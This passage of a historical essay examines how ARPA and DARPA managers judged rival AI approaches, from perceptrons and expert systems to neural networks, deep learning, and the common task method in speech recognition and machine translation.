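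Weak results fit the departures better. Widrow and the SRI group could see for themselves that they were stuck. The equipment of the time was also limited. The Mark 1 filled a room with 512 weights, each adjusted by a motor, and the SRI group had no computer for simulations until 1964. Yovits thought a much larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics then available. The shortage of computers was partly a result of the funding, though, because ARPA had paid for good ones at the symbolic laboratories. More computing power would have let neural network researchers try more ideas, but they would still have needed a way to train several layers.

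ARPA's managers were also close to the people they funded. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had been on the MIT faculty, and he later returned to MIT to run Project MAC before serving a second term at ARPA. ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competition or promised results, as Communications of the ACM describes, although this approach also produced early successes in computer graphics and networking. The timing fits an explanation based on these ties, since funding was already unequal before Widrow and the SRI group gave up. Denicoff's explanation is also less convincing, because if Rosenblatt lost out by promising too little practical benefit, it is odd that MIT got so much money with so few specific objectives.

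Friendship can't be the whole explanation, because ARPA funded the SRI group once it had switched to symbolic AI. Charles Rosen, who helped lead the group, said it took a year and a half to two years to sell the robot project to ARPA, partly because some of the people the group had to convince disliked perceptrons. This suggests that the approach mattered as well as personal ties, but the two are hard to separate because the group had hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it symbolic programming. Olazaran found it difficult to get information about Rosenblatt's later funding, so ARPA's reasons for not backing him are largely inferred.

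O'Brien blamed the Mansfield amendment, a condition in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that required military research to have direct military relevance. The amendment came too late to explain the loss of funding in the mid-1960s. It may explain some of the trouble in Rosenblatt's final years, when he was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to read Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran argues that this reading became official because symbolic AI had established itself as a field, with its own funding and authority. In 1963 the leading collection of AI papers had already left out neural networks, on the grounds that their progress was "barely discernible". By 1969 few people were in a position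 to object. Widrow thought the book had little to do with the more complicated networks he had worked on, but he was busy with antennas and didn't consider it practical to return to neural networks.

Olazaran's account explains well how a theorem about one layer came to be treated as a verdict on the whole field, and why so few researchers returned in the 1970s. It explains less well why they left. Olazaran argues that one side's technical superiority can't explain how a scientific dispute ends, because that superiority is what the dispute decides. But Widrow's inability to train his networks didn't depend on the outcome of a dispute. Unequal funding and the training problem had probably caused most of the decline by 1966, and *Perceptrons* then made it harder to restart the research.

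### Papert's later account

In *One AI or Many?*, written as neural networks were reviving, Papert (1988) retold the story as a version of Snow White, in which a jealous sister science wanted ARPA's money for herself and sent Minsky and Papert as huntsmen to kill her rival. Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind their research. He also said that part of their motive was to stop money and effort going into what he considered misguided attempts to apply neural networks. A funder who took their advice was therefore listening to people with an interest in the outcome, although they were right about the single-layer perceptron.

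In 1988, Papert denied that he and Minsky had wanted to end neural network research. He wrote that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about what perceptrons could do, and that researchers had treated it as a general condemnation because they were all looking for one mechanism that would explain every kind of intelligence. Neural networks were becoming popular again by then, which gave him a reason to say so. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky had told a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". Papert also called the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated" in 1988, which now looks badly wrong.

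Papert saw why early results are so hard to judge. In the 1980s, a small network with more than one layer learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training. A supporter could be impressed that it had learned something a single-layer network can't, while a critic could point out how long it took. Papert advised asking which tasks neural networks were good for, and why some tasks took so much longer than others, instead of whether the networks were good. Research managers could ask the same questions about any new method.

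### Understanding counted against the perceptron

When research managers cut funding for neural networks in the 1960s, the networks were not outperforming symbolic programs, the approach the managers understood. Symbolic programs were proving theorems when a perceptron couldn't recognise a square that had moved. The case is therefore better evidence of how funders use expert opinion than of how they weigh understanding against performance.

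In one respect, the single-layer perceptron was better understood than symbolic AI. Mathematicians could say when its training would succeed and which tasks it could never do. People could read the steps of a symbolic program, but researchers only later worked out that many of the central problems in symbolic AI become unmanageable as they grow. A funder comparing the two approaches in 1969 would have found proven limits for perceptrons but mostly promises for symbolic AI. "Being understood can be a fate as bad as death", Papert wrote, because knowing what a mechanism can do also reveals what it can't.

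In 1969, a manager could have asked Minsky and Papert which of their conclusions were theorems, and they would have had to say that the theorems covered only one layer. The manager could also have asked Rosenblatt how he planned to train a second layer, and he would have had to say that he didn't know. Those answers would not have justified the large machine Rosenblatt wanted, and Denicoff had often heard researchers say that they needed "just one more million dollars". But the answers would have justified paying a few people to keep working on the training problem, which even a grant as small as the Navy's could have covered.

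## How DARPA chose between expert systems and neural networks, 1983 to 2012

In 1986 several groups of researchers described back-propagation, an efficient way to train neural networks with more than one adjustable layer, which Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to find in the 1960s. Back-propagation compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusting the weights accordingly. By then DARPA was three years into a large programme that relied heavily on expert systems. Over the next few years the agency cut its spending on expert systems and started paying for neural networks again.

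Two offices made these decisions, and neither seems to have tried expert systems and neural networks on the same task. One office cut expert systems because they had fallen short of their supporters' promises and because its new director doubted the whole approach. The other compared neural networks with statistical methods.

### Three machines that Congress could picture

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme, which was meant to produce intelligent machines. Only part of the money went on AI software, and the rest paid for chips, new kinds of computers and shared equipment. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe a long argument at the start over how to present the programme.

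Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the underlying technology first and find uses for it later, because he thought nobody could know in advance which research would succeed or when. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, agreed in principle but didn't think he could persuade Congress, so he told Kahn to add clear military applications. When Kahn went into hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan. Her version had three applications, one for each service: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots and a battle management system for the navy.

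Generals and members of Congress who couldn't judge a design for a parallel computer could picture a vehicle that drove itself. They could also check later whether it worked, much as Digital's committee could check whether R1 had configured an order correctly. But from the applications they could learn only what they would get if the research succeeded. To judge its chances, they would have needed to understand the technical requirements. The vehicle needed an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so DARPA was promising to make them at least 70 times faster on a set timetable. Kahn supplied the timetable under pressure from Cooper, on condition that the plan carried no author's name.

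### One expert system for every purpose

DARPA hoped somebody could build a shell, a general-purpose program for applying an expert system's rules, so that the army, navy and air force would only have to add their own rules. The target was several expert systems working together, with a total of 30,000 rules.

Ronald Ohlander, a naval officer with a doctorate in computer science, managed DARPA's AI budget. He received fifty proposals and recommended six. For the general-purpose shell he chose Teknowledge, a young company in California, and Conway insisted that he add IntelliCorp, which had begun in genetic engineering and was running out of money. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had a stake in both companies, and both were building on software descended from MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. The second contract therefore protected DARPA if one company was badly run, but not if the approach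 they shared was flawed.

Allen Sears, a navy pilot who had retrained as a computer scientist, took over the contracts with little formal training in expert systems. About every six months he gathered the researchers he funded and had each project leader report progress to the others. The researchers had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass one another in front of him, so he couldn't rely on their questions to judge the work. According to Roland and Shiman, a manager in his position learned more by watching whether a speaker was confident and held the audience's attention, because speakers without good results rambled and lost it.

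This was a clever way for an outsider to use expert opinion, and it probably helped him tell strong projects from weak ones. But everyone in the room worked in AI, so he could learn little from their reactions about whether the field had taken on something impossible. In October 1986 Sears asked for another $5.4 million for Teknowledge.

Teknowledge delivered its shell, ABE, late and without much of what it had promised. Engineers used it to prototype a planning system for the Pacific fleet, but the company couldn't sell it. IntelliCorp added several of the planned features to its existing product and never produced the general tool. The military projects had to use less powerful software written for one subject at a time.

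Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, lowered his expectations in successive editions of an encyclopedia. In 1987 he wrote that the goal was practical systems with 10,000 rules or more. By 1992 he had dropped his predictions about speed and wrote that there was still no precise analysis of which problems rule-based systems could solve, and no theory of how to enlarge them while keeping their behaviour intelligible.

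### Why support for expert systems fell

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He had already argued in an article on the limits of AI that the field had found no general principles and that expert systems got their results from clever programming for narrow tasks. He doubted that more money would help until somebody had a new idea.

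For his visit to Carnegie Mellon University, researchers there prepared figures on three years of progress in speech recognition, driverless navigation and language processing. He listened for half an hour and told them that he saw no improvement at all. When they asked what he meant, he said he "didn't see any new ideas". He was asking for better principles rather than better performance. He still increased funding for speech recognition, where he thought the work on standard tests was going well.

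Spending on AI and robotics by Schwartz's office fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Its spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, and Schwartz made it clear to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp that they could expect no further contracts. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, remembered contractors having to stand alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall and justify their funding in fifteen minutes or less, which he called "Kafkaesque". But Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

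Schwartz was one of several reasons for the cuts. Sales of specialised AI computers were collapsing because ordinary workstations had caught up with them, and many investor-backed companies were late with their products. Congress wanted results from Strategic Computing, and Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, pressed Schwartz to cut AI further. Schwartz, who moved money from AI into parallel computing as director, also had a personal interest in that field. He had worked on a parallel computer at New York University and had applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it.

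Robert Simpson, who managed some of the AI projects, fought back with a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. The list helped persuade Fields to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. It showed that narrow programs could be built, which Schwartz hadn't denied. Hayes-Roth's later articles suggest that Schwartz was right about the general-purpose shell, but Schwartz may have been too dismissive of the narrow programs, since a customer with one job to do doesn't need a general principle.

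Most of this account comes from Roland and Shiman's history, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. They never got all the records they asked for, and they relied partly on interviews with people who had won or lost funding. The budget figures are therefore probably more reliable than the interviewees' recollections of who behaved badly.

### The Neural Network Study

Schwartz put some money into neural modelling, but DARPA's Tactical Technology Office made a larger commitment. In the summer of 1987, Jasper Lupo of that office asked a small group of advisers to plan an initiative on neural networks. A conference on the subject in San Diego had just attracted almost 2,000 people. In his foreword to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), Lupo recalled that some people expected a new era in computing, while others saw repackaged old ideas and promises.

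The advisers recommended a call for position papers, and almost 300 came in. One adviser, Alfred Gschwendtner of Lincoln Laboratory, also suggested a national study. DARPA agreed and chose Lincoln Laboratory to run the study, with Gschwendtner as its associate director.

The study began with a two-day symposium in October 1987 and ended the following February. Five panels covered theory, simulation, applications, hardware and the general state of the technology, and a sixth planned a research programme. The panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky. Cooper, who had left DARPA by then, spoke about Strategic Computing. The physicist Richard Feynman asked three questions that the participants repeated throughout the study: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and what other techniques could do the same things and how well.

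A manager with no technical training can ask Feynman's questions and follow most of the answers. The panels' answer to the first was modest. Researchers told them about 77 applications, of which four had reached practical use:

- a program that judged the risk of bank loans
- a monitor for a production line that made fluorescent bulbs
- a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words
- a device with a single artificial neuron that stabilised voices on long-distance telephone lines

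The evidence behind the more ambitious claims was thin. One network learned to tell the sonar echoes of a rock from those of a metal cylinder, as a step towards finding mines in shallow water. After training on 104 echoes, it classified 90 percent of another 104 correctly, which compared well with human operators and conventional programs. But a test that small has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish 88 percent accuracy from 92 percent. Real mines also lie among many kinds of clutter that were absent from both sets of echoes.

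The answer to Feynman's third question was the most awkward. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory had trained a network to recognise ten vowels spoken by 67 men, women and children, and its error rate was the same as the best conventional program's.

Supporters of neural networks could reply that, besides being accurate, the networks might be easier to adapt to new tasks. An engineer who wants a conventional vision program to find a mouse instead of a cat has to analyse new data and write new software, while a neural network may only need new examples. A company called Nestor had a network that read about 2,500 handwritten Japanese characters with better than 92 percent accuracy and could learn other alphabets in the same way. Learning from examples is closer to a general principle than anything Schwartz had found in expert systems, although it doesn't explain a trained network's answers.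 The panels still declined to conclude that neural networks would save work. Nobody knew how long a much larger network would take to train, and designing one might take as much effort as writing a conventional program.

### Judges with a stake in the answer

Widrow, who directed the study, admitted in his overview that hype had made the subject controversial. He wrote that neural networks had to solve difficult and important problems in a "unique and superior way" to prove their value. He was also one of the best-known people in the field, and many of the panellists worked in it too. The group that drew up the research plan included John Hopfield, David Rumelhart, Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter, who had each helped develop an important kind of network or training method. Charles Elbaum of Nestor, which had made the loan program, sat on the applications panel. Two members of the simulation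 panel came from a company that sold computers for running neural networks.

Specialists were judging their own field, an arrangement Weinberg had complained about in the 1960s. DARPA took some precautions. The steering committee included the neurobiologist David Hubel and three former DARPA directors, one of them Heilmeier. But the committee's chairman directed Lincoln Laboratory, which was running the study.

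The report would have been hard to produce without the specialists, because few other people knew what neural networks could do. But their interests make some parts of it more credible than others. They had no reason to play down the number of working applications, so four out of 77 is believable, and so is Lippmann's tie. Their recommendation of more money calls for more caution, because they stood to benefit. Their general conclusions warned that without better equipment for simulating and building networks, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". That may have been true, but people in almost any field would say something similar.

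### A $33 million trial

In 1988, DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme, according to *Military Funding*, a web essay on neural networks that reads like student work and takes the figure from an earlier essay by Tyler Folsom. *Military Funding* also quotes Lupo as saying, "The future of machine intelligence is not AI," but it gets his first name wrong, so the $390 million figure is best treated as approximate.

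In November 1988, the Pentagon announced that DARPA would start by spending $33 million over 17 months, about 8 percent of the proposed total, and look at the results before deciding whether to spend more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), a column of short news items. This was still a serious effort. DARPA would spend about $23 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million or so, but that was three quarters of what Schwartz's office spent on all its AI and robotics in 1989.

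According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, researchers in the trial planned to compare neural networks with Bayesian classifiers for speed, accuracy and cost. DARPA would concentrate at first on identifying sonar signals, recognising continuous speech and picking out military targets automatically.

A Bayesian classifier chooses the category *c* that makes

P(signal | c) × P(c)

as large as possible, where the first term is how often objects of that kind produce such a signal and the second is how common those objects are. Suppose that 60 percent of mines and 10 percent of rocks return a certain kind of echo, and that one object in twenty on the seabed is a mine. The score for a mine is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the score for a rock is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the program answers "rock". An engineer can check each of these numbers, and a naval officer who thinks the program should be more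 afraid of missing a mine can ask for a different threshold.

This made Bayesian classifiers a good baseline, the established method that a new one has to beat. If a neural network couldn't do better than a cheap method that people already understood, DARPA would have little reason to pay for it. The comparison also applied Feynman's third question, which the demonstrations in the study had mostly failed to do.

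Alspector and Dietterich write in their 2020 history that evaluations on speech, targets and sonar showed the "clear superiority" of neural networks, but they give no error rates and don't say which methods the networks beat or by how much. Joshua Alspector had also served on the study's hardware panel, and the article lists chips he helped develop among the programme's achievements. The claim may well be right, but it is weak evidence on its own. DARPA continued the programme for eight years in all, which is better evidence. Officials who saw the results evidently thought them good enough, although Lupo had favoured neural networks before the trial started.

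Lee and Lippmann got a different result in the same period. *Practical Characteristics of Neural Network and Conventional Pattern Classifiers* compared eight methods, including two versions of back-propagation, a Bayesian classifier and a decision tree, on two speech tasks and two artificial ones. On almost all the tasks, the differences in error rate were too small to be statistically meaningful, but the methods differed enormously in memory use and training time.

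Lippmann had helped to run the theory panel of DARPA's study, so he had no obvious reason to be biased against neural networks. His tests may not have been part of DARPA's trial, and networks could have done better on sonar or military targets. But his results make it unlikely that networks were better at everything. When two methods make the same number of errors, a manager can choose the one that costs less or the one that people can follow. A small decision tree, for example, is a series of questions that anybody can read.

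### Methods with a theory

In the 1990s many researchers turned from neural networks to methods with better theoretical foundations, especially the support vector machine, whose error guarantee Cortes and Vapnik published in 1995. Funding for neural networks also dipped. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the change partly to the mathematics, but also say that networks had fallen somewhat behind in performance. Since researchers could have both accuracy and a method they understood, the decade is a poor example of giving up accuracy for understanding.

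A support vector machine works from measurements of each example. Choosing them was an important part of the work that the mathematics did not cover, and a person usually had to do it. For face recognition, somebody had to decide which edges, shapes or distances the program should measure. If that person left out whatever distinguishes one face from another, the program would do badly, even though the theorem still held.

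Daphne Koller's work on probability was another departure from the approach DARPA's managers were used to. She wanted to use probability in Dave Gunning's symbolic-logic programme, High Performance Knowledge Base, to analyse records of connections between people, places and organisations. In ordinary logic a connection either holds or doesn't, but in real records it is often only likely. Her group's programs learned from a database how likely one kind of connection was, given the others, and could then predict missing connections.

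Koller recalls that Gunning gave her "some funding" after she persuaded him, even though her work was an outlier. Her methods handled uncertain data better, and Gunning and his colleagues then included them in the call for proposals for their next programme. That programme began in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and aimed to uncover terrorist networks. It also funded Koller. She advised other researchers to have deep technical discussions with the manager and then show that the new method solves a problem DARPA cares about.

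Gunning committed little until he had seen results, so it mattered less whether he followed every argument. The account is probably flattering, because Koller was grateful for the money and told the story in an article that Gunning had helped to organise. The article doesn't include the views of the researchers he turned down. Koller's methods were unfamiliar but not especially opaque, since a person can inspect which connections a model of this kind treats as evidence for which others.

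### Deep learning

DARPA began a programme on deep learning in 2009, when neural networks were still out of fashion. Most neural networks had only two layers of adjustable weights, and support vector machines tended to do better. The best example of a deeper network was one Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2006. A manager who funded whichever method had the best scores would have chosen support vector machines. Alspector and Dietterich don't say who made the case for deep learning, or what evidence persuaded the agency.

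Three years later, a deep network won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Programs in the competition identify objects in photographs, and Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues had trained theirs on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Networks like this learned which measurements to make, so people didn't have to choose them. In a network trained on faces, the first layer typically detected edges, much like the measurements people had chosen by hand, but later layers responded to combinations of edges specific to faces. The guarantees that had made support vector machines attractive had depended on measurements chosen by people, and the learned measurements worked much better.

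Alspector and Dietterich write that DARPA's investment succeeded after this result. They credit the breakthrough to larger datasets, better training methods and faster chips, and don't claim that DARPA paid for the winning network. The technique that came to dominate also differed from the one that had looked most promising in 2009. Hinton's 2006 network had used a training rule related to an older method called the Boltzmann machine, while most of the later successes used back-propagation. DARPA had backed a broad approach, so researchers could change their minds about the details.

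The 1988 panels were right that a lack of computing power was holding neural networks back. They estimated that available machines could process about ten million connections a second, a hundredth of what a fly's nervous system can process. They expected much of the improvement to come from special hardware, such as analogue chips, gallium arsenide and optical devices, and DARPA funded some of it. But ordinary digital chips improved so quickly that they overtook the special ones, and the researchers who made deep learning work used processors designed for computer graphics.

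## How test scores came to decide speech and translation funding

In the late 1980s, Jack Schwartz cut DARPA's spending on expert systems but increased it for speech recognition, because he thought the speech teams were doing well on standard tests. DARPA had introduced those tests only a few years earlier, partly to answer criticism John Pierce had made in the 1960s. Funders took notice when Pierce wrote that a field was wasting money, because he was an executive at Bell Laboratories and had supervised the team that built the first transistor.

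### Pierce's two attacks

In 1964 Pierce became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years. ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no computer had yet translated general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon. After eight years of work, a group at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its computer's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

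A non-specialist could follow much of the committee's evidence. In one study, people read Russian physics papers in either a human translation or a raw machine translation. Those with the machine version read 21 percent more slowly, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The Air Force was paying about $36 per 1,000 words for machine translation with human correction, while outside translators charged $33. There was no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered who wanted work, and no requests for a full-time translator.

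The committee also found that early demonstrations had misled people. In 1954 a computer had translated some simple Russian sentences into clear English. Ten years later, a version of Georgetown's system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" in an article on space biology.

ALPAC wanted some research to continue. It recommended that the government support linguistics as a science, with competent judges assessing proposals on their scientific worth, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for work that used computers to study language. The committee also asked for better ways to measure translations, because the government had no reliable method. Funders seem to have paid more attention to the negative findings. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, wrote that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and made an interest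 in the subject "almost shameful". Some funding continued at first, however. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, listed projects at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

The figures on prices and demand were a good reason not to buy machine translation in 1966, but a much weaker reason to stop working on it, since they showed little about what might be possible in twenty years. Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher whom Pierce consulted, agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without human correction. But he was convinced it would work one day, though he said nobody knew how soon.

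Pierce's second attack was a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, which he wrote alone and less politely. He argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they already know. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. A machine that typed whatever anyone said would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

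Pierce was just as critical of the researchers. *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) quotes his complaint that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that "no simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained". Bell Laboratories stopped its research on speech recognition. According to *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese article named after Pierce's letter, the research resumed only several years later, when the Japanese telephone company NTT sent over a researcher.

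Pierce predicted that speech recognition couldn't work without an understanding of language, a claim only specialists could dispute. He also complained that researchers were working in a way that taught nobody anything, and a research manager could address that problem without knowing whether his prediction was right.

### A target for 1976

DARPA decided to fund speech research anyway, but with a definite target. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, who co-created the Logic Theorist, proposed a five-year programme. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the target as a program that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted subject, and make fewer than 10 percent semantic errors. A semantic error is one that changes what the computer does, so if the program missed a word but still looked up the right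 documents, the answer counted as correct.

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built two of the competing systems, both of which answered questions about a collection of AI papers. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, explains how the first, Hearsay-II, handled the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The system consisted of separate programs that each used one kind of knowledge about speech and posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard". One program cut the recording into short segments and estimated the likelihood of 98 speech sounds for each segment. Another grouped the segments into possible syllables, and a third looked for words containing those syllables, typically finding about 50 candidates for each position. Other programs joined the words into phrases, checked the grammar, predicted which words could come next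 and compared the predictions with the recording. A scheduler ran whichever step looked most useful until one complete sentence scored well enough.

For Harpy, the second system, the researchers combined most of this knowledge beforehand. A computer took 13 hours to merge the grammar and the possible pronunciations of every word into a single network of 15,000 points. Each route through the network was a permitted sentence, pronounced in a permitted way. Harpy worked through a recording from start to finish, scoring how well the sounds fitted each route and dropping any route that fell too far behind the best one. It kept more routes when several were close than when one was clearly ahead.

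Harpy's network came from Dragon, an earlier program by James Baker. Dragon treated speech as a chain of states, with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 69 percent for the first version of Hearsay, although it was five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. People had also still written its grammar and pronunciation rules, so its success only partly supported the statistical approach.

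Harpy met the target with a semantic error rate of 5 percent. Reddy gives 16 percent for Hearsay-II with the same grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one. Erman and colleagues report 9 percent for Hearsay-II, but from a test of 23 new sentences by one speaker. Nine percent of 23 sentences is two mistakes, and a third mistake would have raised the rate to 13 percent, which is over the limit.

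Harpy scored higher than Hearsay-II but was harder to take apart. Researchers could remove one of Hearsay-II's programs and see what difference it made, while to add a new kind of knowledge to Harpy, they had to find a way to fit it into the network. Hearsay-II's builders also wanted a general design for combining uncertain evidence, which the target did not measure. Other researchers soon borrowed that design for tasks such as interpreting images.

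### Why the money stopped anyway

Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true "on time and within budget". But DARPA stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years. Liberman writes that people saw the programme as a failure, though neither he nor Reddy gives DARPA's own reasons.

Given Harpy's limits, a DARPA official could have accepted that it had passed the test and still not have seen what the agency would do with it. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned web history, reports that Harpy took 80 times the length of the speech to run on Carnegie Mellon's computer. A question lasting two and a half seconds would have taken more than three minutes. Harpy also needed 20 to 30 practice sentences from each speaker, and it could only recognise sentences that were in its network. Reddy acknowledged that the design would be hard to extend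 to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, though he didn't think this was impossible.

The programme had also only partly answered Pierce's complaint about knowledge. Reddy estimated that designing a speech system involved 10 to 15 choices, each with 3 to 10 options, and that there were between a million and a hundred million possible designs. The choices also affected one another. Harpy and Hearsay-II differed in many of these choices, so the final scores showed which system was better but not exactly why.

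### Charles Wayne's common task

By the mid-1980s, many American research managers doubted that speech and translation research would ever repay its funding. Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, found a way to restart the work, and in 1986 DARPA began a new speech recognition programme that used what researchers now call the common task method.

DARPA first worked out a detailed description of the task with the researchers and published it. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote and published the scoring software. Every team developed its program with the same recordings, and NIST held back other recordings for the tests. After each test, the teams met and had to explain their methods to DARPA and to their rivals. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) think these explanations were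 especially valuable because teams had to say how each new idea had affected their results. The other teams could copy what worked, and then every team took another test.

For speech recognition the usual score was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the program replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker actually said. Someone who asks "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?" has said eight words, counting "seventy-four" as two. If the program types "as" for "has", the error rate is 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

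A manager who knew no linguistics could use these scores to compare a team that wrote rules about pronunciation with a team that counted patterns in recordings. He didn't have to decide whose theory of language was better, and neither team graded its own work. He could also fund both and compare their results. Goldman thought track records were a novice's best evidence about experts, but they usually take years to build up. Wayne's researchers built theirs through two tests a year. DARPA's 1988 neural network trial also compared rival methods, but the common task method made such comparisons routine.

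The manager still had to use judgement to choose the task. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes the tests of 1991, which used two collections of speech. In one, people read questions and commands aloud, and in the other they asked about flights in their own words while a hidden person played the computer. The second was closer to how customers would talk, and DARPA planned to expand it. DARPA funded ten groups, and AT&T took part without DARPA money, although its Bell Laboratories had once given up speech recognition after Pierce's letter.

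Teams also needed far more recordings than most could afford, so DARPA helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 to collect and share them. The consortium made it easier for small groups to compete and supplied the large amounts of data that statistical methods needed.

### Why the tests suited statistics

A statistical speech recogniser chooses the sequence of words W that makes

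P(W) × P(sound | W)

as large as possible. The first term is how likely anyone is to say those words, and the second is how likely the words are to produce the recorded sound. A Bayesian classifier uses the same sum to tell mines from rocks. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had developed this approach to speech during the 1970s, without DARPA's money.

Suppose the program has to decide whether a sentence begins with "till" or "tell". The sound fits "till" slightly better, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.4. But in the training data, one sentence in 1,000 begins with "till" and 20 in 1,000 begin with "tell". The scores are

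till: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

tell: 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

so the program chooses "tell". A linguist could write a rule with the same effect, but would have to think of it first, along with thousands of others. The statistical program gets its numbers by counting, and they generally improve as the training data grows.

Liberman compares recognising speech to gambling. The sounds are usually ambiguous, so a program that tracks the odds will be right more often than one that follows a fixed rule. Automatic scoring also helped. Some researchers objected at first to two tests a year, but soon they were testing themselves every hour. They could change something, run the scoring software and keep the change if the error rate fell. This method suits a program with many numbers to adjust better than it suits a linguist who needs months to develop a theory and expects the error rate to rise before it falls.

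The scoring was neutral, but the contest still favoured methods that improve quickly with more data. Such methods have an advantage wherever data is plentiful, so this isn't necessarily unfair. A manager who wanted a system to recognise speech in a language with few recordings would have learned less from these tests.

The statistical programs were less opaque than neural networks. A researcher could look up the probability the program assigned to "tell" at the start of a sentence and see that it had determined the output. But that probability came from counting and didn't explain why English speakers use the word that way. Most teams eventually adopted hidden Markov models, which, like Dragon, treat speech as a chain of states with probabilities.

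Liberman concludes from later tests of this kind that error rates usually fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off. If they fall by 10 percent a year, an error rate of 40 percent becomes about 19 percent after seven years. This steady progress gives a funder a reason to continue, but it doesn't show when error rates will level off. On recorded telephone conversations, programs were stuck at error rates of 20 to 30 percent around 2000.

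### Translation has no single right answer

DARPA returned to machine translation in the early 1990s. Wayne wrote in 1991 that the work was only beginning and that developing a way to score translations would be an important part of it. Translation was harder to score than speech recognition because a sentence has many good translations, whereas a recording has one correct transcript.

DARPA supported both schools. IBM's Candide was a statistical system that learned from the French and English versions of debates in the Canadian parliament. Pangloss, which three universities built, relied more on linguistic knowledge that people had put into it, and it translated from Spanish. A difference between their scores could therefore come partly from the languages. IBM's system used the same kind of sum as a speech recogniser. It looked for the English sentence E that made

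P(E) × P(French | E)

as large as possible, so that the first term favoured natural English and the second favoured English that matched the original.

*Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001) describes how DARPA scored the translations. People judged whether each segment kept the meaning of the original (adequacy) and whether each sentence was good English (fluency). Other readers took a comprehension test on the translated text, rather like the readers of Russian physics in ALPAC's report.

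A manager who compares systems on several scores may not find a clear winner. Suppose one system gets 60 for fluency and 55 for adequacy, and its rival gets 50 and 70. An intelligence analyst who reads foreign reports would probably choose the rival, because a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning could mislead her. A company that plans to have a translator check everything might prefer the system whose output takes less time to correct, which neither score measures directly. The manager has to decide what the translations are for before she can use the scores, but she doesn't need to be a linguist to decide that. ALPAC had also insisted that a translation only has to be good enough for the person who wants it.

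### Objections from researchers

Liberman remembers researchers complaining that Wayne's method was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. Pierce had compared speech recognition with schemes for turning water into gasoline, and engineers who agreed with him said that no amount of measuring would make such a scheme work.

Liberman replies to both groups that the method worked. The tests protected DARPA from the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce had complained about, and let officials see progress from year to year. Many groups joined without funding because they wanted to share the methods and data, which suggests they saw some value in the tests.

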